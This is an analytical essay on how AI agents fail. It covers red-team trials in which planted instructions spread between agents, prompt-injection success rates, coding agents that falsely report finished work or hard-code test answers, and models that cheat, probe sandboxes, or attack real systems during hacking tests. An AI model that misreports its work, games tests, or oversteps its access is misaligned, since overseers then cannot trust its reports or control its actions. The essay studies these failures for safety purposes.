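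The third case shows how unsafe rules can pass between agents. A tester persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its chat server and to keep a link to it in memory. The document was stored outside Ash's machine, where the tester could edit it. The tester later added harmful instructions and asked Ash to follow them. When Ash refused, which it did about half the time, the tester reworded the instructions until it complied, sometimes using Ash's reasons for refusing. Ash then tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down, and it removed people from the server. When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash explained the rules and sent the link, although nobody had told it to. *Agents of Chaos* says this extended the tester's reach to a second agent, Jarvis. The evidence shows that Jarvis received the rules, but not that it obeyed them.

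In the fourth case, a tester emailed Doug and Mira, claimed to be their owner and warned that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly treated the email as a trick. They checked by asking the owner's Discord account, which replied that it was still their creator. One agent praised the other's agreement as "good redundancy". But if the warning had been true, the impostor would have given the same reply. Bayes' rule shows why the check was worthless:

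odds after the reply = odds before × P(reply if genuine) / P(reply if hijacked)

Both probabilities are close to 1, so the odds stay about the same. If the second agent relies on the same reply, the odds still don't change much. Two coding agents that approve a change because the same faulty test passed would make the same mistake.

Agents can also make each other more cautious. In case 16, Doug and Mira ran on the same model and received the same request, but only Doug refused. After they read each other's summaries, Doug warned Mira that the tester was probing their files, and Mira said it would stop complying. The researchers found no lasting record of the new policy in Mira's memory files, so it is unclear whether Mira would have followed it after that conversation.

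### Contingent and fundamental failures

The researchers distinguish contingent failures, which better engineering can probably fix, from fundamental ones, which may require a different design. The missing delete tool is contingent. Ash's failure to keep track of who could see its messages may be fundamental, because a private workspace helps only if the agent recognises which of its workspaces are private. Many cases involve both kinds of failure. The distinction resembles the one between incidental and systematic failures, but a systematic failure may also be contingent. For example, training might cause a failure that better training could then remove without any change to the design.

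The researchers argue that there is a fundamental flaw mainly because, as described earlier, instructions and data reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. They conclude that the two are "fundamentally indistinguishable" to the model and that no agent of this kind can reliably authenticate an instruction.

The conclusion is too strong if it means that models cannot tell the two apart at all. In case 12, the agent rejected more than 14 variations of one kind of attack, apparently because of what the messages asked for, and training can make a model better at noticing suspicious requests. But a system that judges messages by their content can still be fooled, so the argument does establish that a model's own judgement cannot guarantee that it will reject an attack.

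Case 8 also looks easier to fix than the researchers' classification suggests. Discord gives each account a permanent number. In the original channel, Ash used that number to spot the impostor, but in a new private channel it relied on the displayed name. It then obeyed the impostor's instructions to delete its memory files and hand over administrative access. A harness that checked the number before allowing such actions would have stopped this attack without changing the model. The researchers suggest a similar fix, though they warn that other platforms may lack a stable identifier.

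The constitution is harder to deal with because an owner may have good reasons to let an agent read a shared document. Blocking all outside text would make a coding agent useless, because it has to read other people's code. But a harness can limit what the agent does after reading, for example by requiring the owner's approval before it removes anyone from a server. An attacker could still manipulate the model but would gain less by doing so.

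The problem persists in more recent tests. *AutoRedClaw* (October 2026) measured automated attacks in two stages, first planting a lasting compromise in an agent and later exploiting it. Against a harness designed for security, the attacks succeeded 48.7% of the time in the first stage and 44.0% in the second. One type of attack succeeded only 19.0% of the time on OpenClaw and 23.8% on another harness, Nanobot, in the first stage, but 66.7% and 69.0% of the time in the second. A test of only the first stage would have made both systems look much safer than they were.

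These rates describe deliberate attacks on whole systems, so they cannot show how much of the weakness lies in the model. They also don't prove that it is permanent. But an attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At a 44% success rate per attempt, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is about 82%. To keep that chance below 1% over 100 attempts, the success rate per attempt would have to be no more than about 0.01%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from refusals, as the tester did with Ash, may succeed more often than the formula predicts. A model that refuses most attacks may therefore still need strict limits on what it can do.

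Agents other than OpenClaw share this weakness. The AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026) presents a demonstration from July in which researchers turned popular agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI against their users during defensive security work. The demonstration shows that such an attack is possible, but it does not measure how often such attacks occur or succeed.

### How far the trial's findings extend

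The most serious objection is that the researchers used OpenClaw in a way its documentation advises against. For security, the project recommends that an agent serve one person and that untrusted people have no direct access to its channels. The researchers also removed the default restrictions on the terminal and the tools. They acknowledge all this in the revised text and call the result a "homebrewed" system. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, has reportedly complained that the study disregarded the security documentation. He argues more generally in *State of the Claw* that a severity score alone does not show that anyone can exploit a flaw.

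This objection weakens the trial as evidence about well-configured agents, but people also run badly configured ones. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts and 358 security-tagged GitHub issues for problems with OpenClaw. It kept 162 posts and 180 issues, and identified 521 instances of known software weaknesses in them, from 59 classes. The study found that conventional weaknesses turned into agent failures when they combined with a model's reasoning, memory, tools and stored passwords. This partly supports the engineering view, since the weaknesses themselves are familiar. Like other collections of reports, the study can't give a failure rate, because the total number of uses is unknown.

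The trial's instructions may also have encouraged some of the agents' obedience. According to the website for *Agents of Chaos*, the agents had "a mandate to be helpful to any researcher who asked". An agent with that mandate could reasonably list files for a stranger, which makes much of case 2 less surprising. The mandate doesn't explain why Jarvis refused to reveal a Social Security number and then disclosed the whole email.

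The trial used only one harness, but later research covers related ones. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tested OpenClaw and five similar systems. It found that agents often treated the early steps of an attack as ordinary troubleshooting, and attributed this to both models and harnesses putting the user's request first. Because the systems are similar, the study broadens the evidence only to a limited extent. But *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* notes that companies often copy or borrow from influential open-source agents, so a flaw in OpenClaw's design could appear in other products.

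Shapira and colleagues did not aim to estimate a failure rate, and the trial does not provide one. A rate can't be calculated from the eleven main cases and five others, because the researchers did not record every unsuccessful attempt. Several testers posed as the owner and failed before one succeeded.

The agents were also only loosely autonomous, since they needed a lot of human help and people started most of their actions. The instruction to check email and respond when appropriate took several days to refine because the agent at first kept answering the same messages. When neither an agent nor its owner could fix a setup problem, the researchers used a coding agent such as Claude Code, which was usually more successful. Dedicated coding agents may therefore fail less often at similar software tasks than these agents did.

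### Coordination and spread

Agents working together can fail even when no one attacks them. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines seven frameworks in which several agents share a task. Some of the frameworks imitate a software company, with agents in roles such as programmer and tester. The researchers identified 14 failure modes in three groups through open coding, which means drawing categories from the data instead of setting them in advance.

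| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Faults in the system's design | Ignoring the task or an assigned role, repeating steps, failing to recognise when to stop |
| Poor coordination between agents | Withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, failing to ask for clarification |
| Weak checking of the result | Stopping too early, checking too little, checking the wrong thing |

In one example, a team of agents wrote a chess program that passed a superficial check but did not follow the rules of chess. Having a tester agent was not enough, because it had not tested whether the program followed those rules. Clearer roles and different workflows helped in two of the frameworks but left many failures in place. The models tested were mostly from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations, from 2023 and 2024. The taxonomy is still useful for describing failures, but its frequencies are weak evidence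 about current agents.

In their guide, Reid and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about organisations that control all their own agents, warning that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". An error may grow as one agent passes it to the next, or agents may agree when they should check independently, which the guide calls conformity bias. Doug and Mira's exchange about the supposed impostor is a small example. Reid and colleagues' guide describes these mechanisms but does not measure them, and it does not cover agents that belong to different organisations.

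Whether a harmful instruction spreads widely depends on how many agents each one contacts and how many of those accept it. Suppose each affected agent contacts n new agents, and a share q of them accept the instruction and pass it on. Each round then affects nq times as many agents as the last. If one agent contacts one other and half accept, nq is 0.5 and the chain affects an average of

1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2

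agents, including the first. If nq is greater than 1, the instruction can keep spreading until it runs out of new agents. In case 11, according to a label on the session log, Ash contacted more than 52 agents about the false accusation. With 52 contacts each, spread would need only about 2% of them to accept the message and pass it on. The trial did not measure that share, and a single burst of messages does not show that later agents would contact as many others.

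Later incidents suggest that interaction between agents deserves closer study, but they don't show how often such failures happen. Krebs on Security (2026) described prompt injection as "machines social engineering other machines" and reported a supply-chain attack on an AI coding assistant, a type of attack that reaches users through software they trust. In August, TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* reported on Claude agents that killed processes, disabled rival accounts and built self-replicating malware. OpenAI's account of a hacking incident in July described agents communicating through hidden files and directory names, but the computer scientist Cal Newport calls the explanation for these "swarms" "relatively mundane" in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* (2026).

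## Whether agents report their own failures truthfully

Developers usually learn the outcome of an agent's work from its own report, and another agent that continues the work later may have little else to go on. An agent makes a false success report when it states that it did something, or that something works, and the record shows otherwise. People then build on work that is missing or broken. Such reports matter on all three views of the failures. A team can't repair an ordinary fault that it hasn't heard about. If training rewards work that looks finished, agents can be expected to err mostly towards claiming success. And a flaw that many users share will reach more of them if every agent reports success.

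### A revert that had not happened

An agent's false report can do harm, as a September 2025 incident described in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* shows. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, edited the configuration of a live service against instructions, which stopped the service from starting. The service was on Cloudflare Workers, a platform that runs customers' programs on Cloudflare's servers. The agent then falsely reported that it had undone the change and that a comparison with the saved version showed no differences, although the edits were still there.

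The agent also crashed the service by adding a library for Amazon's file storage without checking whether it worked on Cloudflare. It said the work was complete and pushed the code before the developer had verified it. The developer reported losing several hours to the agent's mistakes.

The false report made the first fault harder to repair, because a developer who believes the configuration is back to normal will look for the startup problem elsewhere. It is much less clear why the agent made the report. The developer wrote that it "didn't complete the revert", so it may have started one. It may also have compared the wrong files or never run the comparison. A log of its commands would show which happened, but public bug reports rarely include one. Hasan and Biswas label the incident "deception", which in their scheme means an unsupported claim to have done or investigated something. They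 use such words to describe patterns in the output, "not claims about the model's internal intent".

### What each percentage measures

Four studies have measured false reports by coding agents, but their percentages have different denominators. Tang and colleagues used session logs, Hasan and Biswas used issue reports, and Zhao and colleagues used benchmark runs. In the most recent study, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled command-line sessions from *SWE-chat* and compared the claims in one report from each session with the record of what the agent had done. They call a claim unfaithful if the record contradicts it or does not sufficiently support it.

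| Material | Result | Share of what | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session logs | 22.58% | 16,118 breakdowns that developers objected to | Misstating the status of the work |
| Issue reports | 15.7% (86) | 547 confirmed incidents | Claiming to have done or investigated something, without evidence |
| Issue reports | 9.7% (53) | The same 547 incidents | Forging evidence, such as a terminal log |
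| Issue reports | 9.1% (50) | The same 547 incidents | Presenting flawed or unchecked work with great confidence |
| Benchmark runs | 26% | 1,184 failed runs | Claiming success with fabricated evidence |
| Sampled work reports | 37.24% (162) | 435 reports | Making at least one unfaithful claim of any kind |

The 22.58% figure from the session logs is the share of breakdowns that involved a false report, not the share of all work that agents misreport. It represents about 3,640 episodes, or 18 for every 100 sessions. In one episode, a developer asked the agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent answered that all ten parts were in place, but when the developer tried the feature, it failed because the database lacked a column it needed. In 27.56% of the false-report episodes, the agent also broke a constraint, for example by reporting that it had met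 a condition when it had not.

The three counts from the issue reports overlap. Hasan and Biswas at one point add them up to 189, which would be correct only if no incident had more than one of the labels. The number of separate incidents must be between 86 and 189, or 16% to 35% of the total.

Zhao and colleagues use a narrower definition that counts only fabricated evidence, so it excludes an agent that merely writes "done" after failing. The share of failed runs that ended in any false claim of success is therefore probably higher than 26%.

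They also found that fabrication began at or after the point of no recovery in 84% of cases, and exactly there in the median case. They conclude that fabrication is a response to failure, not a cause of it. The timing is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they identify the point of no recovery in hindsight, as the step after which the agent never got back on course. An agent that starts inventing evidence has usually stopped trying to fix the fault, so the fabrication may itself mark that point. Still, in 61% of all failed runs the decisive error came at least one step before the point of no recovery, which suggests that fabrication usually follows some other mistake.

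The 37.24% figure is the best estimate of how often agents misreport ordinary work, because it doesn't depend on anyone complaining. Its sampling error is about plus or minus 4.5 percentage points. The figure is also the broadest measure, giving a miscounted to-do list the same weight as a repair that never reached the customer. Individual claims were wrong less often. Yang and colleagues tested an automatic detector on 2,356 claims, and the detector's published accuracy implies that about 480 of them, or one in five, were unfaithful.

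Most unfaithful claims probably go unchallenged. In the same collection of 5,785 sessions, Tang and colleagues had labelled 1,221 episodes as false reports, or 21 per 100 sessions. Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim in 37% of reports, although they looked at only one report per session. The definitions differ, but developers would have had to object much more often to catch most of these claims.

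### False claims about real work

Many false reports concern work that the agent actually did. Yang and colleagues collected 339 cases in which a developer challenged an agent's claim and the agent then admitted the error or corrected it. In 69.3% of them, the agent overstated what its work had achieved. In 13.3% it misdescribed an action, a number or the result of a check, in 12.4% it gave a faulty technical explanation, and in 8.3% it misattributed work or information. A few cases fall into more than one group.

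One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to the main project, but the pull request tracked a contributor's separate copy, so the requested change never reached the pull request. Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" on the live service. The health check result was real, but it came from the previous version, and the new one had not started. A third agent added commands to create missing database tables and told the developer that the tables would now exist. The routine it relied on skipped every command because each began with a comment.

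Passing tests are therefore poor evidence that a report is true. The tests may cover the code and leave out whether anyone delivered it.

After a developer objected, resolving the problem took a median of three more messages from the developer and about six minutes of recorded agent time. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes. These figures are modest, but they cover only the false claims that someone noticed.

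### Reward, lost information or plain error

One explanation is that training rewards apparent completion, as in the earlier calculation about a grader that misses some faulty work. Yang and colleagues cite the example of Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that learned to predict what an agent's tools would return. It began inserting assurances of success into its predictions, and an AI judge then gave it higher scores, although the predictions were no more accurate. This shows that a grader that accepts unsupported assurances can teach a model to make false ones, but not that the companies behind coding agents use such graders.

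Another explanation for a false report is that the agent has lost track of the system's state. In the benchmark run where an agent built a website in the wrong place, it had failed to enter the project's folder. No error appeared until 17 steps after the point at which Zhao and colleagues judged the run beyond recovery. If the agent had finished during those steps, it would have reported success without having seen an error.

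A third possibility is plain error, in which the agent checks too little or checks the wrong thing. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), which tested a coding agent on business software, lists "code-level success mistaken for task-level success" among the agent's failure modes. In one task, the agent ignored a rule that days off must be consecutive and reported that it had completed the schedule. Much newer models show the same weakness. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine models chains of 5 to 15 large requests, each building on the agent's own earlier code. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed the whole chain in only 18.5% of its attempts. Failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

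*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, compares the agents' reports with the record. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion, while none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure was wrong. The reward explanation fits this pattern, but plain error would produce it too. An agent that wrongly believes it has finished will stop and say so. One that wrongly believes it has failed will often keep working and discover its mistake, so this error is less likely to reach the final report.

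In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that the final version of its program produced the required output, although it had run only earlier versions. That could be simple carelessness. Claims that contradict something the agent has just seen are more informative. For example, Qwen3.6 called its research agent complete and validated, and said that every citation resolved, one round after a judge had found no matching citations. Qwen3.6 had the information it needed, though it may have failed to use it.

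Tang and colleagues could not tell from the logs what caused about 48% of the false reports. Faulty code and false reports occurred in the same session 1.2 times as often as chance would predict. Plain error would produce that pattern, since an agent that believes its faulty code works will report success. But session length could also explain it, since long sessions give every kind of breakdown more chances to occur.

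### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

Researchers can learn more by giving agents tasks that agents cannot complete honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) introduced tasks whose tests conflict with the written specification. Suppose the specification asks for a function that doubles a number, but one test expects 7 when the input is 3. A correct function will fail that test, so an agent can pass only by taking a shortcut, such as adding a special rule that returns 7 for that input.

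In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave such tasks to three current Claude models in the same harness. Half of the impossible tasks had one altered test, and the other half had tests that contradicted each other. No model passed any of the contradictory tasks, because a single special rule cannot satisfy them. Ghosh also checked whether the agents mentioned their shortcuts in the text they wrote while working and in a requested final report. The disclosure columns below include nine shortcuts from extra runs in which the agent knew an AI reviewer would read the transcript.

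| Model | Impossible tasks passed | Shortcuts disclosed while working | Shortcuts disclosed in the requested report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 180 (21.7%) | 0 of 47 | 47 of 47 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 180 (2.8%) | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 120 (1.7%) | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The harness was the same for all three, so the large gap between Sonnet and the others must come from the models. Sonnet and Opus mostly wrote no text while working, so they failed to mention the shortcut but stated nothing false. A developer who saw only the passing tests would still have been misled. The agents had not lost track of what they had done, since every one identified its special rule in the requested reports, for example by writing that the tests passed "only because I hard-coded one test input".

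Adding one sentence to the instructions greatly reduced the number of shortcuts Sonnet took. On the same 60 tasks, it took 22 shortcuts with no notice, 8 with a notice that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, and 6 with a notice that a human reviewer would. It also took 6 with the sentence "This session is recorded," and one with an instruction not to special-case tests. Its results on solvable versions of the tasks hardly changed.

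Training that rewards passing tests could explain this, as could an unclear request, since an agent may reasonably infer that the developer wants the tests to pass by any means. Inability cannot explain it, because the model and the tasks stayed the same. The most effective sentence did not mention an observer, so the agent may not have been responding to a risk of detection.

The shortcuts also came early, at a median of the model's fourth turn. In 16 of 55 cases, the agent wrote the shortcut before running any test. The number of consecutive failed tests predicted shortcuts no better than chance. The fabrication on Terminal-Bench, by contrast, mostly began after a run could no longer be recovered. The two behaviours probably have different causes, though both make failed work look successful.

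In a later trial of 40 runs, the task required Sonnet to write a report. In five runs, its first command created both the code and a report stating that the tests passed, although it had not yet run them. The tests then failed. Sonnet corrected all five reports before finishing, and none of the 40 final reports contained a false claim of success. An agent that ran out of time before making the correction would have left a false report.

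The contrast with the 37.24% in ordinary sessions is large, but the work was also very different. Each of Ghosh's tasks involved one function that the agent could test with one command, while real projects include deployments and user interfaces that are much harder to check. The experiments also covered only one company's models, and the agents were asked to report anything the user should know, which invited disclosure.

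### The question of intent

None of the percentages above measures deception in the everyday sense, which requires an agent to recognise a failure and report the opposite to mislead. An agent's apology is poor evidence of what caused its behaviour, even when it is as explicit as this one from Hasan and Biswas's collection: "I tried to blame the user instead of admitting I broke it".

Ghosh tested for concealment more directly by giving Sonnet a second terminal and falsely describing it as unrecorded. If Sonnet had only learned from the notices to hide its shortcuts, it should have taken more of them and made them through the second terminal. It took four shortcuts in 60 tasks with the second terminal and six without it, and made none of the four through that terminal. The experiment was large enough to rule out a full return to the original rate of shortcuts, but it had only a 41% chance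 of detecting an increase half that size.

In three other runs, Sonnet changed the impossible test so that it would pass, ran the tests, and restored the original in its next action, leaving no trace in the final files. These runs are harder to interpret because the edit may have been innocent. A programmer might do the same to check whether the other tests pass.

On this evidence, most false reports of success in ordinary work are more likely to be unchecked conclusions than lies. Training may still be why agents check their work too little and overstate their results. Yang and colleagues propose testing this directly by training a model with feedback on individual claims, keeping the tasks the same, and seeing whether its reports improve.

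Their detector gives an idea of what such training would require. In the earlier scoring example, accepted work earned 1 point and each false claim that the grader caught cost a penalty p. If the grader catches a share c of false claims, claiming success stops paying once

p > (1 − c) / c

The detector, built on GPT-6 Astra, caught 87% of unfaithful claims, so a penalty above 0.15 would be enough. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 60%, which would require a penalty above 0.67. The detector also flagged about 2.2% of faithful claims. If those errors are independent, an accurate report with ten claims has a 20% chance of at least one undeserved penalty. A model might respond by claiming less, or by learning to word false claims in ways the detector misses.

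## Whether newer models fail less

Coding agents changed quickly between early 2025 and late 2026, so failures recorded a year ago may be a poor guide to current ones. If the engineering view is right, every kind of failure should be declining, whereas if the built-in view is right, faulty code should be declining faster than disobedience and false reports.

### Fewer breakdowns, in different proportions

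Tang and colleagues found that breakdowns per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Their linear fit drops by 0.000264 a day, which amounts to about 12 fewer breakdowns per 100 messages over the whole period. In that time, constraint violations and false success reports grew as a share of all breakdowns, while the shares of wrong diagnoses, overreach and faulty code shrank.

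The number of violations per message is the breakdown rate multiplied by the share of breakdowns that are violations, so it can fall even as that share rises, if the breakdown rate drops enough. The figures in this table are hypothetical.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdowns per message | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Share that are constraint violations | 30% | 45% |
| Constraint violations per message | 0.048 | 0.027 |

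Violations fall by 44% here, even though their share rises by half. With the same drop in the overall rate, violations would become more frequent only if their share passed 80%. In the real logs, the rate averaged 0.132 per message in editors and 0.051 on the command line. A fall of 0.12 from that sort of level is a drop of well over half, so violations per message almost certainly fell too.

This doesn't prove that the models improved. Command-line sessions are more common in the later data and have fewer breakdowns per message. If the rate in each setting had stayed constant, a complete move from editors to the command line would still have lowered the overall rate by 0.08, two thirds of the fitted fall. Constraint violations would have risen from 32% to 49% of breakdowns, while falling from about 4.3 to 2.5 per 100 messages. The pattern in the hypothetical table could therefore appear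 without any change in the agents.

Tang and colleagues recalculated the trends in shares separately for each setting. The share of constraint violations still grew significantly in both. The share of false reports also grew in both, but the increases could be due to chance, so its overall growth may be due to the move to the command line. Pooling the settings can mislead, because the share of misread intent fell in the combined data but rose slightly in each setting.

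Other changes are harder to separate. About 70% of the editor sessions don't identify the agent, and the larger collection doesn't record the model. Many of the 2026 users came from a different logging tool. Developers who read less of an agent's work will object less, which would look like improvement. But one message on the command line can set off far more work than one in an editor, so the decline per unit of work may be steeper than the decline per message.

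### What Anthropic's tests found

AI companies publish the results of safety tests on new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 compares that model, released in September, with several predecessors. Claude Fable 5.1 is the same model with stricter safeguards.

For its main test, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions in which an investigator model tried to draw out bad behaviour from the model being tested. The investigator played the user, wrote the tested model's instructions and could give it real tools on isolated computers, sometimes through the Claude Code harness. Some scenarios continued real sessions in which a model had acted destructively or recklessly. A judge model then scored each session on several dozen kinds of behaviour.

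| Behaviour of Mythos 5.1 | Compared with Opus 5 | Compared with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring explicit constraints | Less | Less |
| Falsely claiming to have finished | Less | Less |
| Trying to reach outside its sandbox | About the same | Clearly less |
| Acting without required approval | Slightly more | Less |
| Accepting claims of permission it can't verify | More | About the same |
| Misaligned behaviour overall | Slightly more | Less |

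The first two rows, which cover the two kinds of failure whose share grew in the session logs, suggest that more than coding skill is improving. The approval row shows that obedience can improve in one respect and worsen in another. A new release may also do worse than earlier ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic rated the model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

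The scores depend on which scenarios Anthropic chose, so they are useful for comparing models but don't measure how often those models fail in ordinary work. Anthropic also acknowledges that the test includes little on very long runs or on several agents working together. Mythos 5 was both an investigator and the judge, so the test could miss a weakness that Claude models share.

Anthropic checked a fixed set of tasks in its own training runs for episodes in which the model's final report clearly contradicted its actions. The rate was 0.59% for Opus 4.6, 0.18% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.16% and 0.30% for other recent models. The checker flagged only blatant cases, so these rates aren't comparable to the 37% of ordinary work reports that contained an unfaithful claim.

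Successful cheating on a large group of coding tasks also fell, from between 0.12% and 0.44% for earlier models to about 0.06%. But attempts remained common. On tasks shared across recent models, each model looked outside the task's own materials for answers, reference solutions or hidden tests in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, with Mythos 5.1 at the low end.

One finding is more direct evidence that training causes overreach than anything in the session logs. Some training tasks required the model to operate a computer through its screen but presented a login page without giving it a password. Guessing common passwords earned a reward. When Anthropic tested its models on new tasks of this kind, every model looked for a way past the login in 100% of runs. Mythos 5.1 tried something more drastic in about 20% of runs. An audit found that around half of the computer-use training environments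 rewarded such behaviour or left an opening for it. Anthropic removed these environments from future training, so this may be a systematic failure that better training can repair, but whether the removal worked won't be known until later models are tested.

Newer models can also improve by following instructions better while their default behaviour stays the same. According to All Things How, a website that summarised the Opus 4.7 system card, three successive Opus models cheated equally often in one test unless told not to.

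| Model | Cheating by default | Cheating when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% |
| Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Every figure is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 runs per cell. With that many runs, the drop from 37.5% to 12.5% is probably real, but the rise before it may be due to chance.

Anthropic also tests specifically for destructive actions. The model is partway through a task, short of time and unable to ask anyone, and faces a problem that is hard to solve without side effects. To do well, it must look for a safe solution, and it loses credit for giving up at the first difficulty. Another model simulates the results of its commands. All Things How reports that Opus 4.7 mentioned being under evaluation more often in this test than in the general audit, where it did so in fewer than 1% of transcripts. A good score could therefore partly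 reflect the model recognizing that it is being tested.

Attacks through planted instructions complicate the comparison further. The security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Without extra filters, 57% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, compared with 87% against Fable 5 and 91% against Opus 5. But every success counted against Fable 5.1 was against an older model, Opus 4.8, to which Anthropic's safeguards redirect requests that look like hacking. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The safeguards may have diverted the most obvious attacks, which would make the new model look more resistant than it is. Still, a developer who chooses a new model may get an old one, with its weaknesses, for part of the work.

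Public comparisons for other companies' models are less detailed. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's model was about as well aligned as its predecessors but posed slightly more risk because it was more able to act.

### When tests reached real people

The main outside evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which discovered in July 2026 that models had acted against real people during its hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. In the worst case, apparently the one Christiano cited, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says the incident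 did no real-world harm.

Nine of 43 is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%. That rate comes from a hacking exercise with the model's cyber safeguards off, and it would be wrong to expect a similar rate in ordinary coding. The model's reasoning is more widely relevant. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in other companies' models, so one company's training probably isn't the whole explanation.

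Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this comes from better training or from the models' awareness that they are being evaluated. The disagreement matters for coding agents because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will behave worse in real use.

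The measured rate of a rare failure also depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. All four happened in hacking tests where an outside partner had told the model it was in a simulation but had mistakenly connected the test to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe, so the rate was about 1 in 120 million. But in most of those transcripts, the model probably had no chance to reach an outside system. In its first search, Anthropic checked about 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests in which it thought internet access was possible, and found three of the four cases, or about 1 in 47,000. That search left out some transcripts with internet access, including the one with the fourth case.

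### What FrontierCode 2.0 measures

In October 2026, the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that grades whether a project's maintainer would merge an agent's changes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scores 49.1%, compared with 32.4% for Fable 5.1, 45.5% for Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, only about ten weeks after Fable 5.1.

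A gain of almost 17 points is strong evidence that the newer model does more usable work. It is also relevant to some kinds of overreach. According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog, an agent in the first version of FrontierCode worked alone on one issue in a container, and graders ran hidden tests on its changes and checked them for poor coding practices. If version 2.0 works in a similar way, an agent that rewrites half a project to fix one bug should lose points.

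However, the score is a poor measure of harm. As with the earlier benchmarks, a grader that sees only the finished changes would miss reckless steps, and there is no developer to set limits. A score of 49.1% also does not mean that the other changes were dangerous. Rejecting a change takes a maintainer some time, but merging one with a subtle fault may do more damage.

### More work and more access

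The total number of failures depends on how much work people delegate as well as on how often agents fail:

expected loss = tasks × serious failures per task × average loss per failure

On FrontierCode 2.0, the share of changes that fell short dropped from 67.6% to 50.9% between the two Fable models. If a team with similar tasks delegated a third more work, it would receive as many unusable changes as before (67.6 / 50.9 ≈ 1.33).

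Use has grown much faster than that. In Stack Overflow's surveys, daily use of agents rose 2.6-fold over roughly the period Tang and colleagues studied. If breakdowns per message had fallen from 0.16 to 0.06, as in the hypothetical table, and each daily user had sent as many messages as before, the total number of breakdowns would hardly have changed.

Each task can also contain more chances to fail. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can work for days and coordinate more than a thousand other agents. At the 0.01% ceiling mentioned earlier, a project in which a thousand agents each produced 50 responses would contain five attempts to get around restrictions.

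How much damage a failure does depends partly on what the agent can access. In Tang and colleagues' logs, command-line agents had about 60% fewer breakdowns per message than agents in editors. But when command-line agents damaged a system, the damage reached something outside the project, such as an online service, in 7.8% of cases, compared with 1.6% in editors. Combining these figures with the share of breakdowns that did any damage gives about 3.1 cases of outside damage per 10,000 messages on the command line and 1.9 in editors. A setting with fewer failures can therefore have more that cause damage outside the project, though these estimates rest on only about 49 cases, and the two groups had different agents and tasks.

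### Whether capability removes failures or changes them

Greater capability should remove many failures that come from weak programming. A model that knows a tool well sends fewer malformed commands, and when a command fails, it can use the error message to fix it. Among the malformed commands that Tang and colleagues could see had been corrected, the agent had corrected 20% without prompting, compared with 3% for breakdowns in general. Mehtiyev and Assunção also found that differences between harnesses shrank as models improved, so capable models apparently make up for some faults in the software around them. Anthropic's results on ignored constraints and false claims suggest that the gains extend beyond programming.

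One argument is that greater capability makes failures rarer but larger, because a capable model can find routes a weaker one would miss. Anthropic checked its training environments for ways to cheat, but it relied partly on older models that couldn't find some of them. In an outside partner's test, Fable 5.1 submitted code to a compiler outside its sandbox to read files it shouldn't have been able to reach. This happened in one of thousands of trials, and Fable 5 had done the same. Neither model altered anything or hid what it had done.

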